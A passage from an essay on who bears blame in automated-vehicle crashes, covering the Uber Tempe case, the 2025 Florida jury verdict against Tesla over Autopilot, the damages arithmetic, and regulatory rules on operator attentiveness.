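Accounts still differ on what Vasquez was looking at. Records from a video app show that her phone was streaming throughout the trip. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports her lawyers' claim that the video was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If they were right, she was still not watching the road, but her employer's software had helped to distract her.

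Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber.

### Whether the blame was misplaced

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, who had to both watch the road and enter notes on a tablet. Supervisors had recordings from cameras inside the cars but rarely looked at them. The NTSB also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails.

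The website Visual Expert describes this ranking as highly surprising. If the investigators accepted that people become less vigilant when monitoring a highly automated car, it is odd to rank one such person's lapse above the decisions that gave her the task. However, complacency explains a wandering gaze better than it explains playing a television show on a phone, which most people can choose not to do even when they find a job dull.

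The agency's ranking also has no legal force. By regulation, the NTSB does not assign fault, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. But newspapers quote the probable cause first, and few readers will know about these limits.

Tempe only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had enough control over the outcome to deserve some blame, so the blame was not purely misattributed. But several people at Uber had made decisions that each removed a safeguard, and only Vasquez, who was in the car, faced a criminal court. Her lawyer told the judge that with one employee in the car, "It was not a question of if but when".

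A criminal court is also poorly suited to dividing responsibility. The court in this case had to decide what to do about Vasquez, and because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against her employer's.

### The case for holding operators responsible

The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. There is a serious argument for holding operators to that duty, because those who expect to answer for a lapse have a reason to keep watching. That reason would weaken if courts excused distracted operators because monitoring is difficult. Someone also has to answer to the victims. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine cannot be accountable to society in the same way.

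Carmakers have made a similar argument to their customers. When Tesla released Autosteer in 2015, Elon Musk said it was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but that they were still responsible and had to keep holding the wheel. Prosecutors have applied the same principle to private drivers. In 2022, California charged a man with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, running on Autopilot, went through a red light and killed two people. Newsday describes this as probably the first felony case against a driver using a partially automated system.

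Uber had assigned responsibility in advance. It banned phones, had a disciplinary policy for breaches, and told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but Vasquez still looked away from the road.

That does not show that personal responsibility is useless, because Uber hardly enforced it. The phone ban was part of a larger policy booklet, and operators did not have to sign it separately. Supervisors rarely checked the videos, so an operator who broke the rule had little reason to expect any consequence unless there was a crash.

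When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and relieved the driver of note-taking. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also had operators sign the phone policy and limited them to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. Because these changes both clarified the driver's responsibility and made the job easier, it would be hard to tell which of the two caused any improvement in attention.

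The threat of punishment is most likely to deter deliberate choices, such as starting a video. It can do much less to stop attention from drifting after a long uneventful stretch, because the operator does not choose this and may not notice it. A company can address drifting attention with shorter shifts, a second person or an alarm, but an operator working alone cannot.

### The Florida verdict

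Unlike the court in Arizona, a jury in Miami divided responsibility for a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

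At the time, Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that required the driver to watch the road constantly. Tesla argued that the distracted driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had not done enough to keep drivers attentive and had let them use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. They also said the name misled people about what the system could do.

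On 1 August 2025, the jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter:

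19.5 + 23.1 + 200 = $242.6 million

The first two amounts appear to be only Tesla's third of the losses. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to reduce the compensatory damages to no more than $69 million, a request that makes sense only if the full amount was higher than that. If $42.6 million is 33 percent, the total is

42.6 / 0.33 ≈ $129 million

McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs in a separate case.

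The jury thus gave the driver most of the blame, as Elish would expect, but still held Tesla partly responsible. It reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, after a full trial with evidence on how Tesla had designed and described Autopilot. In that respect the case is closer to the Therac-25 accidents than to the first days after the Tempe crash. But legal procedure may explain the different result better than time does. A civil jury can assign percentages of blame to several parties, including one who is not in court, whereas the Arizona prosecutors had to decide separately whether to charge each one.

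### When the operator's share protects the manufacturer

The outcome in Florida depended heavily on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault could not recover any damages from Tesla.

Suppose a driver suffers losses of $10 million in a crash, and a jury finds the driver 67 percent responsible and the manufacturer 33 percent. A state that divides damages by fault would award the driver $3.3 million. A state that bars claims from anyone mostly at fault would award nothing on the same findings. If the jury had found the driver 40 percent responsible instead, the manufacturer would owe $6 million in either state.

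Under the second kind of rule, showing that the driver was careless reduces the manufacturer's share of liability and, past a threshold, eliminates it. This is the closest that either case comes to a moral crumple zone in law. The effect is strongest where the operator is also the victim.

The driver's behaviour decided an earlier case, the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla of any blame, according to Marquette University Law School. The Florida case was the first in which the victim was a bystander. There have been too few verdicts to say how juries generally divide fault between drivers and manufacturers.

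The Florida result may also not last. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states support Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. On the figures above, that limit would be

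3 × 42.6 ≈ $128 million

and would reduce the total to about $170 million. Tesla has also argued that the Constitution limits the punitive damages to no more than the compensatory award against it, which would bring the total down to about $85 million. Either reduction would leave the 67–33 split unchanged.

The victims' side told the appeals court in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness rather than any defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

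Two interest groups have joined the argument over deterrence. A manufacturers' association says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability gives companies an incentive to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

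The lawyers make the same argument about the company that the prosecutor in Tempe made about the operator. Anyone who expects to be held responsible for a failure has a reason to prevent it. If that holds for both, a court does the most to prevent failures by holding each party responsible for what it could have changed. McGee could have left the phone on the floor or stopped the car before picking it up, but only Tesla could change how Autopilot checked that he was watching.

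### What regulators require in advance

Courts consider these questions after someone has died. Regulators can require a company to show beforehand that its operators will be able to do their job, but nobody required this of Uber in 2018. The United States had no federal safety standards for automated driving systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, invited developers to submit reports on their approach to safety, but it did not require the reports or publish any evaluation of them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test automated vehicles in California alone.

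Switching off the Volvo's automatic braking did not violate any federal standard either, because none required cars to have it. Uber could legally remove both that safeguard and the second operator, and rely on one person's attention instead.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing systems the Act classes as high-risk be able to override and stop them, among other things. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

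Vasquez had both of those abilities, since she could steer and brake at any moment. But an overseer must also be paying attention when needed, and a regulator can check in advance how a company intends to keep its operators attentive. After Tempe, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the safety reports compulsory and assess whether each company's plan included adequate monitoring of its operators' engagement. It also urged Arizona to require anyone applying to test automated vehicles to submit a plan for managing operator inattentiveness, and to have a group of experts evaluate the application before granting a permit.
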